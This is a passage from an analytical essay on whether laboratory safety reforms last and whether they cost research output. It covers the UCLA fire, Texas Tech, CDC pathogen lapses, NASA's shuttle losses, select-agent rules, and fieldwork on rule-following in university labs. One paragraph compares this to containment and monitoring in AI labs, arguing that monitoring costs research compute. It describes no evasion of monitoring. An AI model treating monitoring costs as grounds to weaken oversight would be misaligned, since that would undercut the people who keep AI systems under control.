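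The agreement also required each campus's safety director to certify twice a year, under penalty of perjury, that the campus was in substantial compliance, and it allowed Cal/OSHA up to three unannounced inspections a year. But the district attorney permanently dropped the criminal charges when the agreement was signed, so the main sanction for breaking it was a penalty of up to $500,000. That was at most about 2% of the $24 million that the university's head office alone spent on the settlement and related costs, so it can't have been the main reason for complying. Fear of another death or prosecution seems more likely, along with the safety directors' reluctance to sign something false.

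Harran's case took longer. In 2014 he accepted an agreement that included 800 hours of community service, and a judge later dismissed the charges (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran* reports that the dismissal came nine months early, over the prosecutors' objections. Legal fees for Harran and the Regents came to about $4.5 million. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) repeats a calculation by Sangji's sister Naveen that the money would have bought about 86,000 lab coats.

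### UCLA's figures

UCLA's own account, *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014), begins by reporting that nobody could say how many laboratories or researchers the university had. It also reports that in eleven chemistry laboratories, cabinets for chemicals that react violently with water had stood directly under the emergency showers for more than a decade.

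Safety staff replaced informal inspections with a 91-point checklist. Every month, a senior officer repeated one of each inspector's visits to see whether the results matched. Inspectors returned within 48 hours for serious faults and within 30 days for minor ones. If a professor still did nothing, the complaint would normally go to the department chair, then the dean, then a vice chancellor. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, counting people once for each class they attended. From autumn 2010, inspectors also made unannounced visits to see whether people were wearing protective equipment.

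| UCLA laboratory inspections | Late 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced equipment inspections | 255 | 221 | 898 |
| Deficiencies found | 124 | 52 | 67 |
| Deficiencies per 100 unannounced inspections | 49 | 24 | 7 |
| Laboratories with a serious fault at a scheduled inspection (all of 2010 in first column) | 38% | 29% | 27% |

The unannounced visits are the best evidence, because researchers couldn't prepare for them. Lab-coat violations fell from 7 per 100 laboratory groups in 2010 to under 1 in 2012. But Gibson ran the safety office both before and after the fire, so he was partly evaluating his own work. The series also starts almost two years after Sangji's death, so it has no baseline from before the accident. In 2012 inspectors visited some groups more than once, and a group may be more careful for a while after a visit.

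Even in 2012, scheduled inspections found a serious fault in more than a quarter of laboratories, and from 2010 to 2012 roughly 85–95% had a problem that required a revisit after 30 days. Radiation inspections on the same campus led to 48-hour revisits less than 5% of the time and 30-day revisits less than half the time. UCLA had inspected radiation work at a steady rate for years because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required it. This suggests that permanent outside enforcement works better than a burst of effort after a death, but the evidence is modest because radiation users are a smaller group, face a different hazard and may be more careful anyway.

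Gibson and colleagues also describe an unplanned effect. Some researchers threw out hazardous chemicals they no longer used to avoid the nuisance of writing procedures for them, which permanently removed part of the hazard.

Gibson and colleagues say they had not yet established whether the accident rate changed. A few years would hardly have been long enough to tell. If UCLA had averaged one serious burn a year and the reforms halved that rate, it would expect two burns over four years instead of four. But even with no improvement, it would have a 24% chance of two or fewer. Compliance is easier to count, so most of the evidence on reforms concerns lab coats and certificates rather than injuries.

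### After the settlement expired

The agreement ended in July 2016. The following April, UC safety staff described the results at a symposium whose programme appears in Stuart (2017), *After the Settlement*. They were frank, although they were describing their own work.

Wong and Palmer (2017), in *Continuing to Promote Careful Chemistry in the Post-Settlement Era*, listed the measures still in place: free protective equipment, compulsory training, safety committees led by professors, and chemical safety officers who mostly had doctorates and so had more credibility with the scientists. They also called some chemistry departments and safety offices "worn out". On one campus, people thought the reforms had gone too far.

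While the settlement was still in force, UC staff held mock inspections on eight campuses to prepare for Cal/OSHA's visits. They found people without coats, glasses or gloves, and laboratories with hundreds of procedures for individual chemicals but too few for the processes people carried out. Someone had jammed a pipette tip into the mute button of a fume hood alarm. The settlement's end can't explain these lapses. They fit Meyer and Rowan's idea that a gap between rule and practice exists from the start better than they fit slow drift, although a single round of visits can't show whether the gap was growing or closing.

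The settlement's rules had covered 8 laboratories at UC Merced, the smallest campus to report, and the campus afterwards applied them to all 80. In *Moving on After the Settlement*, Smith (2017) said the campus had some work to do on both training and written procedures, but gave no current percentage for either. The settlement had required 95% for both. Compliance may have eroded, or the campus may still have been bringing in the 72 laboratories that had never been under the agreement. The campus was doing better on lab coats, which had become a line in its annual budget, and had issued 235 of them that academic year.

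Smith thought everything in the settlement was already law. *Laboratory Safety at UC* (Young and Smith, 2013) had said that it added stricter approval of procedures and reporting of injuries. Both agree that most of the requirements were old. The settlement mainly added compliance checks, which have since expired.

Scale was a problem at UC Davis, where only about 50 of the roughly 1,000 principal investigators on campus were chemists. *Continuous Improvement Opportunities in the UC System Post-Settlement Agreement* (Jakober and Decker, 2017) lists tight budgets, staff turnover and resistance to change among the difficulties of going further.

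Some of the rules remain in UC's standing policies after the agreement ended. UC San Diego's *UC Laboratory Safety Policies* require all laboratory workers across the system to take the basic safety course, and the campus pays centrally for protective equipment. A checklist on UC Santa Cruz's *Principal Investigators* page still calls for staff to sign procedures for chemicals on the settlement's list. These pages are undated and are poor evidence of what people do in the laboratory. UC San Diego's *UC Regents Laboratory Safety Settlement for the Department of Chemistry-Biochemistry* presents the agreement's duties as current and states that a certification form "will be available soon", which suggests that nobody has revised it for a long time.

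The UC reforms did not collapse when the obligation ended. Nine months later, the parts backed by a budget, a permanent employee or a system-wide policy were doing well. The written procedures, which take professors' time, were the weakest part both before and after. Nine months is too short to tell whether the stronger parts would last. Whether the reforms also led UC scientists to publish less is a separate question.

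### Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University was preparing nickel hydrazine perchlorate, an explosive, for a project funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. He had made about 100 times the laboratory's informal limit. The compound detonated, and he lost three fingers and suffered permanent damage to an eye.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, published *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* in 2011. The research group had had two near misses before the explosion. The injured student had witnessed one of them, in which someone mistakenly scaled a preparation up to 30 grams. The university had no formal record of either. Buntz adds that faculty reportedly made fun of colleagues who wore lab coats, and that the grant came with almost no safety requirements.

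The board told Texas Tech to extend its safety plan to physical hazards such as explosions, and to set up a system for reporting incidents and near misses. It also asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories, which the society did. The problem extended beyond Texas Tech. The board's report cited 120 laboratory mishaps at universities, according to Scientific American.

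The board can't issue fines or orders. Federal workplace safety law does not cover state employees in Texas, so Texas Tech also had no equivalent of Cal/OSHA. The funder had more power, and it shut the project's laboratories for ten months. That is a severe penalty for a research group, much worse than UCLA's first fine, but a funder can impose it only while there is a grant to suspend.

It is hard to say how much of the reform survived at Texas Tech. The board closes a recommendation when the recipient shows that it has adopted it, which in this case meant creating a reporting system. This accident would have been prevented if a student who had made too much explosive had reported it, and closing the recommendation does not establish that students will do so.

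### The CDC in 2014

The CDC could not claim ignorance, as UCLA and Texas Tech could to some extent, because it publishes the manual that other American laboratories follow.

In June 2014 one of the CDC's high-security laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria to kill them and sent the samples to colleagues who worked with less protection. Staff had sent the samples after seeing no growth at 24 hours, but the treatment had not reliably killed the bacteria. About a week later someone noticed colonies on a plate still in the incubator. Dozens of employees had to be treated as possibly exposed, though none fell ill. Weeks later the CDC's leaders learned that another of the agency's laboratories had contaminated a fairly harmless poultry flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. The recipients had reported the mistake in May, but the news took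 about six weeks to reach the agency's leaders.

The CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014) acknowledges that the same anthrax laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out material it wrongly believed to be free of live bacteria. Laboratory staff changed their methods after that incident, but the agency never made the lesson a rule for every laboratory and every new technique.

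The CDC's response was broader this time. It stopped all transfers of biological material out of its high-containment laboratories until each laboratory had passed a review. It closed the two laboratories involved, appointed an official to oversee laboratory safety, and brought in outside advisers. In 2015 it created a permanent senior post for laboratory science and safety. But the CDC was mostly enforcing these measures on itself. The Department of Agriculture inspects the CDC's laboratories because the CDC helps to run the federal programme that regulates work with dangerous pathogens.

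In December 2014, five months after the moratorium began, staff sent the wrong Ebola samples from a maximum-containment laboratory to a less protected one, where a technician may have handled live virus. She was not infected. The reforms were still new, so it seems more likely that they had not yet changed laboratory practice than that staff had forgotten them. The evidence from later years is mixed. In early 2020 a CDC laboratory contaminated the first American test kits for Covid-19. This quality-control failure put nobody at risk of infection, so it is weak evidence about containment, but in both cases staff released material without checking it adequately.

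Such failures are also hard to count. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, lists 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which American laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely. Regulators had identified only 10 of them. If regulators know of about half the incidents, a falling count may mean better containment or worse reporting.

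### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The longest interval, 17 years, was at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and the night before the launch they advised against it. By then NASA had come to treat the damage as normal, as Vaughan described.

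A presidential commission under William Rogers investigated the Challenger accident. NASA grounded the shuttle fleet for 32 months and redesigned the booster joints, adding a third seal and heaters. It also set up a safety office at headquarters that reported to the head of the agency. After the commission disbanded, NASA had to enforce the reforms itself, because no outside regulator had authority over whether a shuttle was safe to launch.

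Columbia was lost in February 2003 with another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which there were pictures. In October 2002 a large piece had hit a booster, but managers let the next flights go ahead without solving the problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing but did not get them.

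The board also reviewed the Rogers reforms. The headquarters safety office still existed, but it had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, whose funding depended on the programmes they were supposed to check. The board thought this arrangement had never met the commission's intention. The shuttle programme had also weakened over time, as its workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002 and it lost much of its purchasing power.

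The redesigned joints, by contrast, worked until the last shuttle landed in 2011. Once UCLA had moved its emergency showers, nobody had to renew the decision. Engineering changes seem to last because undoing them takes effort, whereas an independent safety office can lose its independence through a series of ordinary budget decisions. But the new joints protected only against a repeat of the same accident, and the safety office was the part of the reform that might have caught a different one.

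NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew. This was weak evidence that the flights were safe, because even with a 1 in 100 risk of disaster per flight, NASA had a 42% chance of completing 87 missions without one. A researcher's clean record with a risky shortcut is weak evidence for the same reason.

### How long organisations remember

Case histories can't show whether NASA was typical. Two statistical studies examined this question in industries where serious failures happen often enough to analyse.

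Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied orbital rocket launches since 1957, most of which carried satellites rather than people. They examined how a launch's chance of failure depended on the number and timing of the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations with more past failures did better on later launches, while past successes made less difference. Organisations also retained lessons from failure longer than lessons from success, and learned more from big failures than from small ones.

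Researchers usually represent this kind of fading with a simple rule. An organisation's knowledge in one period is a fraction *λ* of what it knew in the period before, plus whatever it has just learned. Small differences in *λ* compound. After 17 years, the time between the Challenger and Columbia accidents at NASA, an organisation that keeps 90% of a lesson each year still has about 17% of it, while one that keeps 80% has about 2%.

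Estimates of *λ* vary widely. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied American shipyards in the Second World War, and its results implied that a yard which stopped building would have only about 3% of its production knowledge left a year later. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data from the same yards and found much slower forgetting. Any particular half-life for safety lessons is therefore unreliable, especially one taken from shipbuilding.

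*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) starts from the observation that companies can't give full attention to safety and innovation at once, and finds that drug companies alternate between the two. After a serious error, such as a drug that turns out to harm patients, a company focuses on safety and makes fewer errors for a while. As the error recedes into the past, the company turns back to innovation, and the risk of another serious error rises until one happens and the cycle repeats.

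The rocket study finds that lessons from failure last, while the drug study finds that companies swing away from them. They may both be right about their own industries. A failed launch destroys what the organisation was trying to sell, so reliability also serves commercial success. With a drug, extra caution delays the product, and the harm from too little caution falls mainly on patients. Containment in a research laboratory seems more like the drug case, so the rocket results probably overstate how long the lessons of a laboratory accident will last.

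Both studies are observational. Launch organisations that failed repeatedly may have shut down, leaving the better learners in the data. A drug company that has just had a disaster may make fewer errors because it launches fewer drugs, or because a more ordinary year tends to follow a very bad one.

### What investigators miss

Investigators work backwards from a disaster, which makes the warnings stand out. The missing lab coats found in October 2008 were a good reason to act, but a poor way to predict which lab would have a death. In late 2010, after nearly two years of reform, UCLA's inspectors were still finding 7 lab-coat violations per 100 groups, which implies around 50 groups among the campus's 712 principal investigators. Nearly all of those groups would have carried on for years without a serious fire.

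To learn which warnings matter, investigators would need to examine similar laboratories that had the same faults but no accident. Few have the time or legal authority to do this. Their job is usually to establish what happened and who was responsible, and their findings can depend on who investigates. Cal/OSHA's first inquiry into Sangji's death ended in modest fines, but its second, a criminal investigation, concluded that UCLA had "wholly neglected its legal obligations", as the Daily Bruin (2012) reported.

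Evidence also disappears before anyone records it. Nobody documented the state of Sangji's fume hood straight after the fire, because officials first asked Harran to shut the experiment down safely. UCLA's fire investigators never interviewed Sangji, although she lived for 18 days. Kemsley listed several explanations for the plunger coming out but could not choose between them. Reforms then tend to address what investigators could establish, such as the missing coat and training record.

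Other institutions may draw a different lesson from the one the investigators intended. In Scientific American's *In the wake of the Harran plea deal*, an academic said administrators at another university had responded to the prosecution by warning scientists that they would be on their own legally if something went wrong. Such a warning gives scientists a reason to be careful, but also to keep quiet about near misses.

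Follow-up is the weakest part of the record. Gibson and colleagues' figures stop in 2012, when the settlement was a few months old. The Columbia board examined the Rogers reforms thoroughly, but only because a second crew had died. As with Rasmussen's court reports, the sample leaves out successes, which probably makes erosion look more common than it is. The UC talks may be biased the other way, since the speakers were responsible for maintaining the reforms. A better test, which would cost little compared with either accident, would be to send unannounced inspectors with the first year's checklist to a random sample of laboratories five and ten years after the reforms.

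## Whether stricter safety rules reduce research output

Many academic scientists regard safety rules as a burden on research. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) cites a survey by *Nature* and UCLA in which a fifth of respondents said that the rules had made them less productive. A real loss of productivity would give any laboratory under pressure a lasting reason to let its rules lapse. But if scientists overestimate the loss, that mistake causes much of the resistance that safety officers meet, and better information might reduce it. Researchers who tested the claim by counting papers found anything from almost no effect to a fivefold rise in the cost of each paper.

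### Wet and dry laboratories

Galasso and colleagues studied the safety reforms that followed Sheri Sangji's death at UCLA. Chemists' output was rising anyway, so comparing it before and after the reforms would not have isolated their effect. The researchers instead compared wet laboratories, where the reforms applied, with "dry" laboratories, which do theory and computation and were not subject to the new rules.

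Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of the reforms by subtracting the change in dry labs' output from the change in wet labs' output over the same years. Dry labs at the University of California (UC) published about 6.3 articles a year each up to 2008 and 9.2 a year afterwards. Wet labs had been publishing 0.3 fewer than dry labs, so without the reforms they should have reached about 8.9. Any shortfall from 8.9 is the estimated reduction in output due to the reforms.

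This assumes that the gap between the two kinds of lab would otherwise have stayed the same. Nobody can check that directly, but the gap did not change significantly from 2004 to 2008, which gives the assumption some support.

Galasso and colleagues studied 592 chemistry labs on nine UC campuses, excluding Patrick Harran's, where the fire happened. Chemistry PhD students classified 512 as wet labs and 80 as dry. The researchers counted every journal article the labs published from 2004 to 2017, just over 50,000 in all. They adjusted for the calendar year, for permanent differences between labs, for how long each principal investigator had been at UC, and for each lab's output over the previous three years.

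Wet labs published 0.28 fewer articles a year than the comparison predicted, a loss of about 3%. The standard error was 0.488, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.24 fewer articles to 0.68 more, or from a 14% loss to an 8% gain. The result stayed close to zero when Galasso and colleagues weighted articles by citations, tried other statistical models, or kept only scientists who had stayed at UC throughout. Output dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered, though the dip was too small to distinguish from chance. Galasso and colleagues suggest that labs developed routines for complying and that safety officers simplified the forms.

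### How large a slowdown the study could have missed

The study does not rule out a large loss of productivity. Its interval includes a 14% loss, nearly as large as the 15% that other economists found when labs unexpectedly lost their equipment. It also includes 11%, the fall in productivity that Gowrisankaran and colleagues found in American coal mines that tightened safety after disasters. Chemistry World's *Research productivity is not a hostage to good safety in the lab* therefore went too far in reporting that the study debunks the view that safety reduces productivity.

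If the reforms had reduced output by 5%, a study with this standard error would have had only about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The chance is about 44% for a 10% loss and reaches 80% only when the loss is around 15%. A study like this would probably fail to detect the 9% loss from a rule that adds an hour to every ten-hour experiment.

The estimate for UCLA alone is almost exactly zero, but its standard error is 1.048. The true effect there could have been two articles a year in either direction, more than a quarter of a typical lab's output.

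Two features of the design might also hide a loss. The comparison treats every year from 2009 as "after", but at UC Davis training and inspections did not increase much until after the legal settlement of July 2012. If the other campuses besides UCLA were as slow, about a third of their "after" period came before the main change. The comparison also adjusts for recent output. If the reforms reduced a lab's output in 2010, this adjustment would lower the model's predictions for that lab from 2011 to 2013 and so hide part of a lasting decline.

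Funding could also have hidden a decline if it had grown faster for wet labs than for dry ones. Galasso and colleagues had no figures for individual labs, but national surveys showed that funding grew faster for computer science than for chemistry after 2009, which would have made the reforms look worse than they were. Wet labs also kept pace with dry ones at universities outside the UC system, so a national boom in wet chemistry was probably not hiding a decline at UC. A loss of 20% seems very unlikely, but a loss of 5–10% would fit the data reasonably well.

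Galasso and colleagues interpret their result with a small model in which a principal investigator chooses research effort, *r*, and safety effort, *s*. The best choice of research effort is *r* = 1 − *ρs*, so safety work makes research harder if *ρ* is positive and helps if it is negative, perhaps because it reduces interruptions or because good students prefer a safe lab. They infer that *ρ* is small because the reforms were large and output hardly changed, but a moderate *ρ* would not have changed output much either. If *ρ* is 0.2 and new rules double *s* from 0.3 to 0.6, research effort falls only from 0.94 to 0.88, or about 6%, which the study would usually fail to detect.

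Galasso and colleagues published the paper in *Research Policy* in 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison elsewhere. The most useful repeat would be at a university that tightened its rules without having had an accident. At UC, the rules came at the same time as a fear of prosecution (safety officers described many professors as "terrified"), so the effects of the two can't be separated in the data.

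### Flammable and unfamiliar chemicals

A lab can change what it studies without publishing fewer papers. Galasso and colleagues looked up which chemicals each UCLA paper mentioned and whether those chemicals count as dangerous under the international labelling system. On average, wet labs did not reduce their mentions of dangerous chemicals relative to dry labs, which model chemicals' properties on computers and so mention dangerous ones too.

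The change occurred in the labs that had relied most on dangerous chemicals. Of 42 wet labs whose heads stayed at UCLA throughout, 8 counted as high-hazard. Compared with the other 34, these 8 went on to publish 1.17 fewer papers a year that mentioned dangerous compounds, mainly because they published 0.97 fewer that mentioned flammable ones. They also became 17 percentage points less likely to mention a dangerous compound new to UCLA in a given year, though no less likely to mention a new safe one. Their papers mostly about dangerous compounds stayed closer to the labs' earlier work, according to a language model's comparison of the abstracts.

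Eight labs is a very small sample, and the 95% interval for flammable chemicals only just excludes zero. The labs were also chosen for their unusually high use before 2009, and extreme labs tend to drift towards the average even without reform. But the difference in flammable chemicals shrank again after 2015, which such drift would not explain. The spread of "green chemistry", a movement to use less harmful substances, is also a poor explanation, because papers mentioning environmentally hazardous compounds did not fall significantly.

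The recovery in the use of flammable chemicals suggests that labs cut back until they had safer procedures and then resumed, so research was mostly delayed rather than lost. The drop in unfamiliar dangerous compounds looks more like lost research, because nobody knows what those experiments would have found. Avoiding them may still have been worthwhile, as chemists are most likely to misjudge a reaction they have never run before. Galasso and colleagues have no injury figures for these labs, so they can't say how much the caution improved safety.

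### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

American microbiologists faced a harsher change. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and, in 2002, a bioterrorism law. The two laws restricted who could handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the government considers most dangerous. Laboratories had to register, put staff through security checks and admit inspectors. These rules mainly guard against theft, but they are also a form of containment, since they are meant to keep dangerous material inside approved laboratories.

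Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured the effect in 2010 by dividing the number of research papers on anthrax and Ebola by the federal money spent on each. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Morse (2015) gives their figures in *Pathogen Security*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
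|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Dias and her colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, and the laws can't have caused that. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. Both organisms came under the same laws, so the laws alone don't explain the difference. Ebola laboratories may already have worked under such tight restrictions that the laws added little, or something besides the laws may have raised the cost of anthrax papers.

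Increased funding could also explain a fall in papers per dollar after safety rules tighten. According to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*, the main federal institute for infectious disease research had $270 million for bioterrorism in 2002 and at least $1.5 billion for 2003. If funding rises sixfold and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall by two-thirds, even with no change in the rules. New scientists need training and equipment before they can publish, and some of the money was for developing vaccines and drugs, work that doesn't always lead to papers.

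Morse adds that Dias and her colleagues did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of keeping infected animals in high containment. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants, although that should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. Morse's objections still seem sound, although he is not a neutral critic. He works at the CDC, which helps to enforce the rules, and he co-chaired the committee that drew up their first version.

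The figures from before 2002 also look odd. Seventeen papers per million dollars means $59,000 a paper, which is very cheap for work on anthrax. Perhaps the funding databases missed some of the money behind the early papers. If the records improved after 2001, papers would appear to have become more expensive even if their real cost had stayed the same.

The laws did burden researchers, though. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research funds, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Army virologist Lisa Hensley told Grant that she had waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter a maximum-containment laboratory. By 2010, newcomers were waiting six to nine months to enter a lower-level laboratory where they could train. The Army has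 additional rules, so the laws Congress passed did not cause all of that delay.

*Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley, 2002) reported a CDC forecast that the rules would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. At the old rate of 17 papers per million dollars, the lower sum would have paid for less than half an anthrax paper and the higher sum for about twelve. A small laboratory facing a bill near the top of that range might well have given up.

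Some of the harms scientists feared did not happen. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus from the field and no loss of collaboration between American institutions. The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose. The laws probably made each paper more expensive, but the fivefold figure most likely overstates their effect because it also reflects a funding boom.

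### Random inspections in California

Neither publication study could assign stricter rules at random. Cal/OSHA came close to this between 1996 and 2006, when it randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

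Injuries fell by 9.4% (95% interval 2% to 16%) at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 40%). These intervals are converted from the abstract, which appears to give them on a logarithmic scale. Levine and colleagues took their injury data from insurance claims rather than employers' own logs, because inspectors often make employers keep better logs, which makes injuries seem to rise.

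They found no sign that employers paid for this in lost business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, against 5.6% of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be chance. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, gave estimates for the firms that were still operating:

| Effect of an inspection on | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
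| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Large job losses are therefore very unlikely, but sales could have fallen by 8% without the study detecting it.

Levine also estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of that came from lower insurance claims. The rest depends on executives' guesses in a survey, where many put the hidden costs of an injury, such as lost production, at two to five times the direct cost. The true saving may still be large.

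The study was also less random than its title suggests. The US Department of Labor noted in a review that Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the draw for inspections, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The department rated the evidence as moderate, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to pick workplaces for inspection from 13,251 with some of the highest injury rates in the country. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being picked reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, which just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), and had no significant effect on sales, employment or survival. That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because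 about a fifth of the workplaces picked were never inspected and about a quarter of those passed over were inspected later. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The lottery makes it more credible that inspections prevent injuries at little cost to employers, though the estimated benefit depends on how it is measured.

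These results concern a single inspection to enforce existing rules. As Levine acknowledged, the California study does not measure the cost of rules that employers follow whether or not an inspector comes. Firms in the comparison group would have the same cost, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

### Why the results differ

The publication studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Galasso and colleagues count papers per lab, while Dias and her colleagues count papers per dollar. If UC had spent 10% more on each lab and got the same number of papers, papers per lab would not have changed, but papers per dollar would have fallen by 9%. UC did spend more. At UCLA, yearly safety inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012, and the university bought protective equipment centrally.

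The rules also differ in when they add work. A chemist at UC writes a procedure once and can reuse it, and a lab that doubles its experiments does not need twice as much training. Elizabeth Casman, who led the Carnegie Mellon study, said select agent researchers had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same room. That work grows with every experiment. After an inspection, an employer may only need to repair a machine guard.

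Biosecurity rules can also create work beyond what they explicitly require. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed people affected by the American rules. They note that a review committee has to read every proposal to find the few that a policy covers. Some laboratories had to run new experiments just to satisfy the record-keeping requirements.

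The effect on research also depends on who pays for safety. A professor has little reason to resist lab coats that UCLA buys, but a microbiologist who has to buy cameras out of a research grant can do less research. Employers in California recovered some of what they spent because injured workers had been costing them money. Select agent laboratories recover almost nothing. They filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved theft. The security rules may have prevented some thefts, but most of the harm from those thefts would have fallen on the public, not the laboratories.

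Containment in AI labs seems closer to the select agent case than to the UC one. OpenAI's monitoring takes computing power away from research whenever a monitored model runs, and it mostly protects people outside the company. An AI lab has an advantage over the microbiologists because it can automate its record-keeping, but it would still be a mistake to cite the UC result as evidence that AI containment barely reduces research output.

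### What publication counts leave out

Papers are only a rough measure of experimental speed. One paper may report ten experiments and another five hundred. A lab that runs fewer experiments can keep up its paper count for some time by publishing smaller results or writing up old data. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their importance. Galasso and colleagues found no change in the number of highly cited papers, but a typical lab published fewer than one of those a year, and the interval around that estimate includes a loss of about 30%.

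Publication counts also don't measure working hours. If graduate students do their safety paperwork in the evening, the lab publishes as much as before, but the students lose free time. Galasso and colleagues tried to account for staffing by calculating papers per lab member at UCLA, and again found no significant change. But they had to identify members from the names on each year's papers, so a student who spent the year on training and failed experiments would not be counted.

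Counts of papers per dollar also miss laboratories that leave the field. Berger and colleagues found that the cost of compliance had contributed to some institutions' decisions to stop select agent research, and that delays could push scientists towards organisms the rules don't cover. They didn't measure how often either happened. When a laboratory leaves, its papers and its funding both drop out of the count, and if it published fewer papers per dollar than the rest, its departure makes the field look more efficient.

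## Fieldwork on who follows safety rules in university laboratories

Researchers have to stay in a laboratory and watch to learn who follows the rules after the inspector leaves, because publication counts and injury claims can't show this. Susan Silbey of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues began observing laboratories in 2001, mostly at a private research university in the eastern United States that they call Eastern University.

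Eastern had more than 500 laboratories and no record of a toxic spill or radioactive leak. In 1999 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it for five days and recorded over 3,000 violations. The EPA and the university agreed that all but one were minor. The inspectors were more worried that they couldn't work out who was responsible for what.

Eastern avoided a fine by signing a consent decree, a binding settlement that gave it five years to build a safety management system other universities could copy. The new system made scientists and their departments, rather than central safety specialists, responsible for following the rules. Departments got coordinators, who inspected laboratories and tried to persuade researchers to correct problems. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes what happened between 2001 and 2007, drawing on observations of meetings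 and laboratories, interviews, surveys and documents. Eastern's leaders wanted the system to work and spent heavily on it, so this was a favourable case.

### The path of one inspection finding

*Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) uses the same fieldwork to examine how Eastern decided what should happen after a violation. From its account, readers can follow a fault, such as a broken sash (the sliding glass front of a fume hood), through the system.

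The laboratory's safety representative, usually a student, technician or junior researcher, checks the room every week and will probably be the first to notice a problem with a fume hood's sash. But the weekly checks don't go into the university's database, so the university doesn't officially record the fault until the twice-yearly inspection, when a specialist from the central safety office visits with the department's coordinator.

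The inspectors then inform the principal investigator. If nothing happens, the coordinator can go to the head of department, who can go to the department's safety committee. At one planning meeting, a facilities coordinator acted out this chain, with the principal investigator replying "don't bother me" at every stage until the problem reached the committee, which he called "all powerful". Huising and Silbey thought he was being ironic, because the committee was made up of professors who also didn't want to be bothered.

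A principal investigator who wants the broken sash repaired has to rely on the university's facilities office, which was notoriously behind with its work. Six months later, inspectors may record the same broken sash against a scientist who reported it promptly the first time. Many of the recurring findings at Eastern concerned buildings and equipment, and scientists felt that the staff were the ones who didn't want to be bothered.

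The laboratory could correct a minor lapse, such as a missing lab coat, in a minute, but such lapses recurred because they were rarely recorded. The usual response was a conversation or an oral warning, which nobody wrote down unless it happened during an official inspection. One member of the planning group pointed out that someone could get five oral warnings from five people without anyone realising it was a repeat offence. Researchers preferred oral warnings because they feared that written records would turn small lapses into serious ones.

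Even a written finding can be overlooked among the others. The report Patrick Harran received before the fatal fire at UCLA listed 31 findings. Apart from the missing lab coats and the excess flammable liquid, most were problems such as absent signs, poor labels and missing first-aid equipment.

### Consequences that rarely reach professors

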